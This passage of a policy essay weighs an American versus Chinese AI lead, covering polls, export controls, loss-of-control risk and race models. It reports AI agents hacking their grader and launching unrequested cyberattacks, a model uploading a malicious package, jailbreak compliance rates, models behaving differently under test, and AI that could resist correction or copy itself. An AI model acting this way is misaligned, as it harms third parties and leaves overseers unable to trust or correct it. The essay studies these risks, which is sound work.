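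The offer also has a commercial side. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the organisation as a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". She thinks the popularity of China's open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Developing countries may accept the offer anyway, she thinks, because they cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made in institutions they did not build.

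Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would keep its promises of equality when they conflicted with its politics. Xi said AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Taiwan is building the model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models.

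Xi's offers would give Brazil or Ethiopia access to AI and help with it, but no say over what Chinese laboratories build or how the CCP uses it. The smaller members of Amodei's coalition of democracies would be in much the same position. In both cases, the country with the best AI would keep control of it.

### Chinese replies to Anthropic

Anthropic published its 2028 paper on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China (The Decoder, 2026). In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026) called the timing inexplicable. They argued that Anthropic had three commercial motives for the paper: to look superior by portraying Chinese laboratories as dependent on American chips and distillation, to get Washington to restrict its competitors, and to win customers abroad with the government's help. They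 cited an analysis that put the cost of using Anthropic's models at two or three times that of comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times that of DeepSeek's, and suggested that Anthropic cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts.

Liang and Hu set aside "the merits of these proposals" and never return to them. They do not discuss the paper's central worry, what the CCP would do with better AI, and a Chinese state newspaper could hardly have printed an honest discussion of it.

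Later commentary was harsher. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, asked how Anthropic, a company that believed it was saving humanity, had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It mentioned a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without their consent, an accusation very similar to those Americans had made against Huawei.

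The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic strengthened the case of Chinese critics. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes Chinese internet users mocking a company that had pushed for restrictions on China and now faced a label associated with Huawei. ChinaTalk also saw a deeper irony, since Washington had justified its chip controls on the premise that democracies develop AI differently from autocracies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Beijing benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic, but the contradiction is real. American companies sell their AI partly on its safety and independence, and foreign customers cannot know how long either will last once the national security authorities intervene. They can also see that Anthropic was able to fight the blacklisting in court.

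Jeffrey Ding, an American, gave a better reply to Anthropic than either newspaper or broadcaster. Besides questioning how fast AI spreads, he argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants with China. Chips might one day contain devices for verifying an agreement, and China is less likely to accept them from a country that is trying to cut off its chip supply. Ding allows that the controls might still be justified, but wants their supporters to admit that they would harm cooperation.

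### What Beijing does with its own technology

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies would need permission to export some designs for advanced AI chips.

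The ministry's reasons resemble Washington's. It wants to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union and Japan all manage technology exports, and that China needs to stop others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work. He is right that managing technology exports is normal, which makes it harder for Beijing to call American controls an abuse simply because they invoke national security. China can still object that Washington aims its controls at one country, whereas the ministry says its own draft has no particular target.

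The draft is also milder than Xi's critics might expect. It does not cover technology already public through open releases or academic papers, and most AI technology could still be exported freely. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately. On 22 October a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported.

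For other countries, it matters a great deal whether they use a model online or run it themselves. A Kenyan hospital that uses a Chinese model through a website depends on a Chinese company to keep the service going. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, nobody in China can switch it off. The draft gives Beijing more control over models that users run themselves and leaves online use alone. Washington had also shown that it could cut off foreign users. In June 2026, its order to withdraw Anthropic's two best models took them away from customers abroad.

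Chinese officials may go further. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. At about the same time, Washington was moving to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. The Trivium China Podcast described the two governments as restricting the same flow of models from opposite ends.

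Beijing's conduct is therefore closer to Washington's than Xi's speech suggests. China has given away more of its best AI than the United States has, but it was behind, and a company that is behind has good reason to attract users with free models. Nobody knows how open China would be if it were ahead. The two governments have at least kept talking, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

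### How other countries rate the two powers

Pollsters have often asked people outside the United States and China what they think of the two governments, though not specifically about an AI monopoly.

Gallup asks people every year whether they approve of the leadership of the United States and of China. In 2025 it covered more than 130 countries, usually interviewing about 1,000 adults in each. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, April 2026) reports that in the median country, 36 per cent approved of China's leadership and 31 per cent of America's. In 2024 the United States had led by 39 per cent to 32. Disapproval of American leadership reached a record 48 per cent in 2025.

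Many of the largest falls were among American allies. Approval of American leadership dropped by 39 points in Germany and 38 in Portugal, and Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* puts it at 21 per cent across NATO countries. In Israel, approval rose 13 points to 76 per cent. Gallup did these interviews before the United States left 66 international organisations in January 2026 and went to war with Iran.

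A survey from the following spring, which overlapped with the start of that war, found a larger shift. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May. According to Dhaka Tribune's *Most countries favor China over US* (2026), people viewed China more favourably in 25 of these countries and the United States more favourably in six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. A Pew researcher told WRVO (2026) that this had not happened before in about 20 years of polling. Across 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 per cent to 36.

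In 2023, 57 per cent of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14 per cent had a favourable view of China. By 2026, the figures were 33 and 44 per cent. Opinion has shifted much less in countries that worry about China's military. In the Philippines, 81 per cent called the United States a reliable partner, and 42 per cent said the same of China. In Pakistan, 84 per cent called China a reliable partner, and 36 per cent said the same of the United States.

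Pew also found that a median of 75 per cent of people in 17 middle-income countries said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, while 45 per cent said so of China. This fits the historical record of American intervention, as far as anyone can compare the two.

China's gains do not show that other countries want Chinese leadership. In 45 per cent of the countries Gallup surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of each power. Only 8 per cent leaned strongly towards China and 5 per cent towards the United States. Pakistan, Tunisia and Singapore were among the countries most aligned with China, but Gallup found that dislike of the United States explained this more than enthusiasm for China did.

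### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The survey reached 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports how much people trusted their own governments to do so.

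| Who would regulate AI | Median share who trust them | Median share who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People trusted the United States more than China on AI, which supports the asymmetry claim. But more people distrusted than trusted each country, and they much preferred the European Union, which has strict AI rules and few leading AI companies. That may be part of its appeal, since a government that cannot win the AI race has less reason to weaken its rules to compete.

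Trust varied widely between countries, which the medians do not show. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, while most European publics did not. Only 7 per cent of Japanese trusted China. Kenyans, Nigerians, South Africans and Indonesians were more likely to trust China than not, and half or more in each of these countries also trusted the United States. Many people in poorer countries apparently trust both powers.

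These interviews took place in the first months of Trump's second term, when people in most countries still viewed the United States more favourably than China. People who like a country are more likely to trust it on AI, so the American advantage has probably shrunk since then and may be gone.

### What polls can and cannot settle

We can't learn from polls which power would do less harm, because people can be wrong about how a government behaves. In 2026, 35 per cent of Mexicans told Pew that the Chinese government respected its people's personal freedoms, while 20 per cent said this of the American government. Americans are far freer than Chinese citizens, though Mexicans have good reasons to be angry with Washington. In many countries the United States still scores higher than China on this question, but its lead is shrinking. In Sweden, the share who think the American government respects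 its people's freedoms fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent.

The ratings also depend heavily on who is president. In Gallup's surveys, median approval of American leadership reached 49 per cent in 2009, Barack Obama's first year, and fell to 30 per cent in two years of Trump's first term. Approval of China mostly stayed in the low 30s over the same period. If the American lead in AI were temporary, an American might reasonably reply that foreigners dislike one president and will feel better about the next, but that reply would not answer objections to a permanent monopoly.

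A median of countries also gives Singapore, with six million people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Indians are among the people most favourable to the United States, so weighting the results by population might make them better for Washington.

The polls do measure trust and, to some extent, consent. Anyone who says that American supremacy would be good for the world is making a claim about people who mostly say they do not trust the United States even to regulate AI. They might be mistaken, and a monopoly might still benefit them, but nobody could say they had agreed to it. Even Americans are divided about the aim. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI.

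### Dependence on either power

Critics outside the United States and China often object to the choice between the two. From inside the United States, Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias had earlier compared the collection of the world's data to colonialism and named both the United States and China as its centres.

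Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, which has been one of America's closest allies, made the case for smaller powers at Davos in January 2026. He said that a country that bargains alone with a hegemon bargains from weakness, and he called the result "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". This is the republican worry about domination. He said Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the companies that own the largest data centres.

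Such critics can point to actions by both powers. In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in its capital under the name "Taiwanese". In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court itself, but the court later decided to replace some of its Microsoft software. If ministries, hospitals and armies come to rely on foreign AI, losing access to it could do far more damage than losing an email account.

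The best reply is that most American allies would still choose Washington over Beijing if they had to. Allied governments have acted on this preference at some cost to their own companies. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making machines to China in 2023, and Britain, Sweden and Australia barred Huawei from their 5G networks. Germans may despise an American president and still want American troops to protect them from Russia. Polls in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines show that the public shares this preference for Washington. Polls in Canada and much of Western Europe no longer do, although disliking the American government does not mean wanting to side with China.

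The reply shows which of two great powers these countries would rather have ahead, not that they want either to have a monopoly. Their ability to bargain with Washington depends on the United States not having one. Canada, for example, can turn to Europe, or even to Chinese open models, if American companies or officials ask too much. Gallup's researchers think many countries, American allies in particular, would rather balance their relations with several powers than side clearly with one.

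## Whether the winner would control the AI

Americans who want a decisive lead and foreigners who fear one usually assume that the winning government would control its AI. Bauschard questions this because AI that mattered more than factories, energy and alliances combined would have to be extraordinarily capable, and people might be unable to control it. If it escaped their control, neither the American constitution nor the CCP's discipline would restrain it.

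### Three dangers of a race

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung develop this challenge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence:

- The United States might lose it.
- It might lead to war.
- The developers might lose control of what they build.

Only one country can win a race, and the United States might provoke one and then lose it.

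Katzke and Futerman argued that China might attack to stop an American project. Rendall and colleagues add that governments would find it hard to tell who was ahead, because AI cannot be counted the way missiles can and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side might therefore go to war expecting to win. A nuclear power that was falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch its weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction may be slow to attack, but they will also be slow to guard against losing control of it.

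A state with a decisive strategic advantage could make itself the ruler of a world that now has none. Losing control of superintelligence would be a new kind of danger because, according to the paper, the AI "might itself become the hierarch".

This could happen because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results. The reward is only a rough measure of what they want, and capable systems often find ways to earn it without doing what the developers intended. Good behaviour in training also doesn't reveal a system's goals, because many different goals could produce that behaviour and lead to very different behaviour later. Testing doesn't fully solve this, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

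The AI could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill stands where engineers want to build a dam. Almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once it has been switched off, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather power and resist correction. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It might offer its code to a weaker government and promise to help that government dominate the world. Rivalry between states would help such a system, because one government might protect it from another.

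Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would exist by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and thought nobody could be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity was large or that there was none. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices.

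Suppose that whichever country built superintelligence first had a 40 per cent chance of losing control of it. How that country was governed would then matter only in the other 60 per cent of cases. If the chance were instead 40 per cent for American developers and 30 per cent for Chinese developers, someone who thought that losing control would kill everyone might prefer a Chinese victory, however much they disliked the CCP. The winner's nationality would still matter, but partly because it affected the chance of losing control, which has little to do with elections or human rights.

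A race would probably raise the risk for both countries. Building superintelligence is quicker without making it safe, and Rendall and colleagues expect competitors to take time and staff away from safety research. They also expect more secrecy and less cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems may be those built to gain influence over others. The least cautious developer also determines the danger for everyone, because if nine laboratories think a system is too dangerous to build and a tenth disagrees, the tenth will build it.

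### What the safety comparisons measure

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions than American ones. According to its 2028 paper, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The paper also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

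These figures are at least a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models. The paper's most recent evidence is an independent assessment from April 2026 of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Kimi failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. So the gap in safeguards lasted into 2026, at least for one leading Chinese model. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards the models have.

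But refusing malicious requests mainly protects against misuse, such as a model obeying a terrorist. Loss of control begins when a model disobeys the people in charge of it. A laboratory could train its model to refuse every dangerous request and still not know what the model would do once it was powerful enough to disobey the laboratory. Publishing safety tests is more relevant to control because it lets outsiders see what a company has looked for, though the company may also run tests it doesn't publish.

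Tests for deception are even more relevant, and they do not clearly favour American models. So far there is little sign that censorship makes Chinese models better liars, though some people worry that it will, because developers train them to give false accounts of sensitive subjects. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent. The only American models, two from OpenAI, had rates of 47 and 59 per cent. In a game with hidden roles, an older version of Claude was better at deceiving other players than any of the Chinese models. But OpenAI's open models are not its best ones, and bluffing well in a game is weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers.

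American laboratories do seem more open to outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators, from groups such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check the company's training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. By the end of November the company had begun working with them. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China now worry about AI safety, but says Chinese laboratories' practices have not caught up with American ones.

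### American failures in 2026

The most serious known incident happened at an American company. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to its task. It also tried to hack the "grader" scoring its work, and some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. People in the industry call this the Hugging Face incident, after the model-sharing website that the agents hacked. OpenAI and METR both published reports on it in August.

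Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do far more harm. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic has also had failures. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library for Python, a widely used programming language. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

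People could still stop these systems and repair the damage, so the incidents were not a loss of control. But they are good evidence for part of Rendall and colleagues' argument, because agents that attack their own grader are pursuing the reward rather than what the developer wanted. They also show that the refusal figures are weak evidence of control, since the country whose models were better at refusing malicious users also produced agents that launched attacks nobody had requested.

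The accidents at American companies don't show that Chinese laboratories have better control of their AI. American models are more capable, so dangerous behaviour is likely to appear in them first. American companies also published what went wrong. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, it might not tell anyone outside China, or even anyone outside the company.

### Whether the CCP would stop sooner

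In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, gave a reason to expect China to be more careful. He said the CCP was very afraid that someone, even inside the party, would use AI to usurp its power, so it wanted a way of "stopping everything if it comes to it". He pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for cybersecurity. By Shih's account, Ding said China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were, and had to develop the brakes at the same time.

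Shih expected the party to place people in government agencies and companies who could stop an AI system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had such a team, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

The more obsessed with power the CCP's leaders are, the more reason they have to stop AI from taking it from them, so a trait usually cited against the CCP counts in its favour here. China has also sometimes put other goals ahead of faster progress in AI. In 2026 it turned down advanced Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell, in order to build up its own chip industry, and it publicised court rulings that protected workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. Neither decision was about keeping control of AI, but both suggest that Beijing will accept some delay.

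These brakes might not work on superintelligence. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI down, Shih gave the example of a flood of AI-generated content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Chinese censors have much more practice recognising such content than recognising an AI that behaves well while hiding its aims. Switching off computers at DeepSeek's headquarters would also not stop copies of its open models from running elsewhere.

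The party may want to speed up AI development more than it wants to restrain it. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the authorities encouraged Chinese technology companies to adopt its model, and Xi told industry leaders to speed up technological progress. Shih agreed that the party would invest heavily in AI. The party might also come to rely on AI to enforce loyalty, and then find it hard to switch off.

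The strongest reply to Shih is that officials in authoritarian systems hide bad news. Soviet authorities hid known flaws in the Chernobyl reactor's design from its operators before the disaster of 1986. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus that causes Covid-19. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who saw something alarming would have to report it to superiors and hope that they passed it on. Shih himself says that some of Xi's appointees owe their positions to their dependence on Xi, and such people have little reason to tell Xi unwelcome facts. But Shih rates Ding among the best of the top leaders to put in charge of AI.

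American companies also have reasons to play down problems, since they want to keep their customers and investors. But their employees can speak publicly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also said that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. His post had 172 million views, and he later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

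The United States can also restrain AI, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed, and it did not need party officials inside the company to do so. It is more likely than China to discover that an AI is dangerous, because engineers, journalists and outside evaluators can all raise the alarm. Chinese leaders might act faster once they saw AI as a threat to their own power, but they would first have to learn of the danger. This gives the United States a modest advantage, though the Hugging Face incident suggests that neither country could yet control superintelligence.

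### Whether a lead buys time

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want a long lead partly to give American laboratories time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's assumptions that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. They also doubt his assumption that the American government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump responded to the September call for a slowdown by saying he wanted to stay ahead of China.

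Some evidence points the other way. Amodei says that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, has since recommended measures similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. But recommending evaluators is a much smaller step than giving up months of progress.

In two essays from autumn 2026, Amodei tries to explain how companies could use extra time. In September he wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

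He had become more worried, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, as it did more of the work of building its successors. The coordination he proposed between companies would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed laws to slow AI self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that under these laws a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

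### How American laboratories have used their lead

Anthropic has taken some real precautions. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

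Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April is the clearest case of an American laboratory using its lead for safety. The release protected people from misuse of the model, but it did not show that the company could control a more powerful one. The lead also had military uses. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

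Earlier in 2026, however, Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Just before its shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. The shares rose about 7 per cent after Anthropic announced its delay, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost it much.

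Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself, least of all under the company that is winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's strategy more directly. Amodei says that a careful company in the lead can set an example and start a "race to the top" in safety. Mowshowitz replies that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set that example, it also encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully.

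The larger problem is that several companies share the American lead. If Anthropic pauses for six weeks while OpenAI and Google continue, it falls behind them, though the country's lead over China barely changes. The lead over China therefore gives American laboratories little time for safety unless their American competitors also slow down. A national project would avoid this problem because it would have no American competitors, but it would also concentrate power in the way Forethought fears.

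### How much time would be enough

Slowing down would also use up the American lead. If Amodei is right that researchers need another year or two, the present lead of some months would not be enough. Anthropic's long-lead scenario would provide that much time, but the company describes it as "breathing room" for democracies to set rules. If American laboratories instead used the whole lead to slow down, Chinese laboratories would catch up and the United States would lose the military advantage that Anthropic also wants.

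Slowing down might set the United States back less than this suggests. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Parrack thinks the United States might lose little or no speed overall from a slowdown, because of its advantage in computing power. He also considers that China might pool its chips while American companies could not, or that the export controls might fail. Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

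Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is far too short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on safety research. No plausible American lead is that long, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

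Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If two years would be enough to solve it, a two-year American lead could make a real difference to safety, provided the laboratories used that time for alignment. If alignment needs ten years, the same lead would be too short, and competing for it could make the necessary agreement harder to reach.

Countries can give each other some help before they reach an agreement. No government gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because these devices do not make a warhead more powerful, whereas AI that reliably does what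 its owner wants is more useful to an army or a police force. American officials might therefore hesitate to share alignment methods with the CCP.

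## How large a difference would justify seeking a monopoly

Even certainty that an American monopoly would be far better than a Chinese one may not justify seeking it. In trying, the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. If it held back, perhaps neither country would get a monopoly. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that people very rarely choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China, and more often choose whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. How much better an American monopoly would have to be therefore depends on the odds of each outcome and on what might happen if the United States didn't seek one.

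### An example with invented numbers

The table lists four outcomes, the value of each, and its chance of happening if the United States races for a monopoly and if it holds back. All the numbers are invented and only show how the answer depends on them. The 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race is 10 per cent for war plus 10 per cent for loss of control.

| Outcome | Value | Chance if the US races | Chance if it holds back |
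|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly | 60 | 50% | 15% |
| Chinese monopoly | 20 | 10% | 15% |
| Balance of power | 50 | 20% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 20% | 10% |

Racing is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 42. Holding back is worth 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, which is also 42. A person with these beliefs prefers an American monopoly to a Chinese one by 40 points, but has no more reason to race than to hold back.

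If an American monopoly is worth 80, racing scores higher than holding back, 52 to 45. If it is worth 40, holding back scores higher, 39 to 32, even though an American monopoly is still twice as good as a Chinese one.

Changing the value of a Chinese monopoly makes surprisingly little difference, because racing makes that outcome only five percentage points less likely. Even if a Chinese monopoly is worth zero, the same as a catastrophe, racing wins by only 40 to 39. Racing mainly makes an American monopoly more likely and a balance of power less likely, while also raising the chance of catastrophe. With these odds, an American monopoly has to be worth ten points more than a balance of power for racing to break even.

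### The inputs each side disputes

Supporters of racing mostly dispute the odds assumed for holding back. They expect China to cheat, so American restraint would often lead to a Chinese monopoly. If we move 20 percentage points of probability from a balance of power to a Chinese monopoly, holding back is worth only 36, which is less than racing. The value assigned to a Chinese monopoly then matters much more. If that value is zero, racing is worth 40 and holding back is worth 29.

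Whether China would keep to an agreement depends partly on its terms. In Gan's model of a pause, both countries gain by holding back together, but a race between them is also a stable outcome. In the main example, the pause continues while each country would still have about seven months to respond if the other cheated. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never start the pause. If both did safety research that the other could verify, it would last about 25 months instead of 19. If Gan is right, governments can change the odds that China would keep to an agreement.

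*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two countries begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would prepare for inspections and help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. But Rendall and colleagues warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, in which case restraint would only have delayed it.

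Opponents of racing think a race would be more dangerous than the table assumes. If we move ten percentage points of probability from an American monopoly to catastrophe, the value of racing falls to 36 and holding back becomes the better choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) finds a much larger difference in risk between three AI companies that race and three that obey a common limit on research. The racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The companies under the limit take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent.

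The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and states may not behave like companies. The model also offers little support for the United States slowing down alone, because when one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

Mateusz doubts that racing would have anything like a 50 per cent chance of producing an American monopoly. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. Mateusz also thinks a race without a winner could lead to proxy wars between two countries with AI-enhanced armed forces. In the table, a balance of power has the same value with or without a race. If a balance of power is worth only 30 after a race, the value of racing drops to 38 and holding back becomes the better choice.

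A supporter could reply that a balance of power is worth less than 50, because it would leave the CCP free to repress its own people and either side free to start racing later. If it is worth 40 on both paths, racing scores higher, by 40 to 36.

The table also leaves out the option of keeping a lead without seeking a monopoly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues, much as Parrack does, that the American advantage in computing power leaves room for caution. Suppose a cautious lead gave a 25 per cent chance of an American monopoly, 5 per cent of a Chinese one, 60 per cent of a balance of power and 10 per cent of catastrophe. This strategy would be worth 46, more than either racing or holding back. These odds are invented too, and they assume that China would not see the lead as a bid for monopoly.

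### How fear of a rival makes a race more dangerous

In the table, we can change an outcome's value without changing its probability. In practice the two are linked, because the more a government dreads a rival's victory, the more risk it will take to prevent it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

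A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An American who values an American monopoly at 60 and a Chinese one at 20 has an enmity of two-thirds, because a Chinese victory is worth a third as much as an American one.

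Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its level of safety while the others kept theirs. They found that less enmity always made a disaster less likely. By their formulas, with two teams and a *μ* of 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent if both teams know how capable they both are. If neither team knows even its own capability, the same change cuts the chance from 50 per cent to zero.

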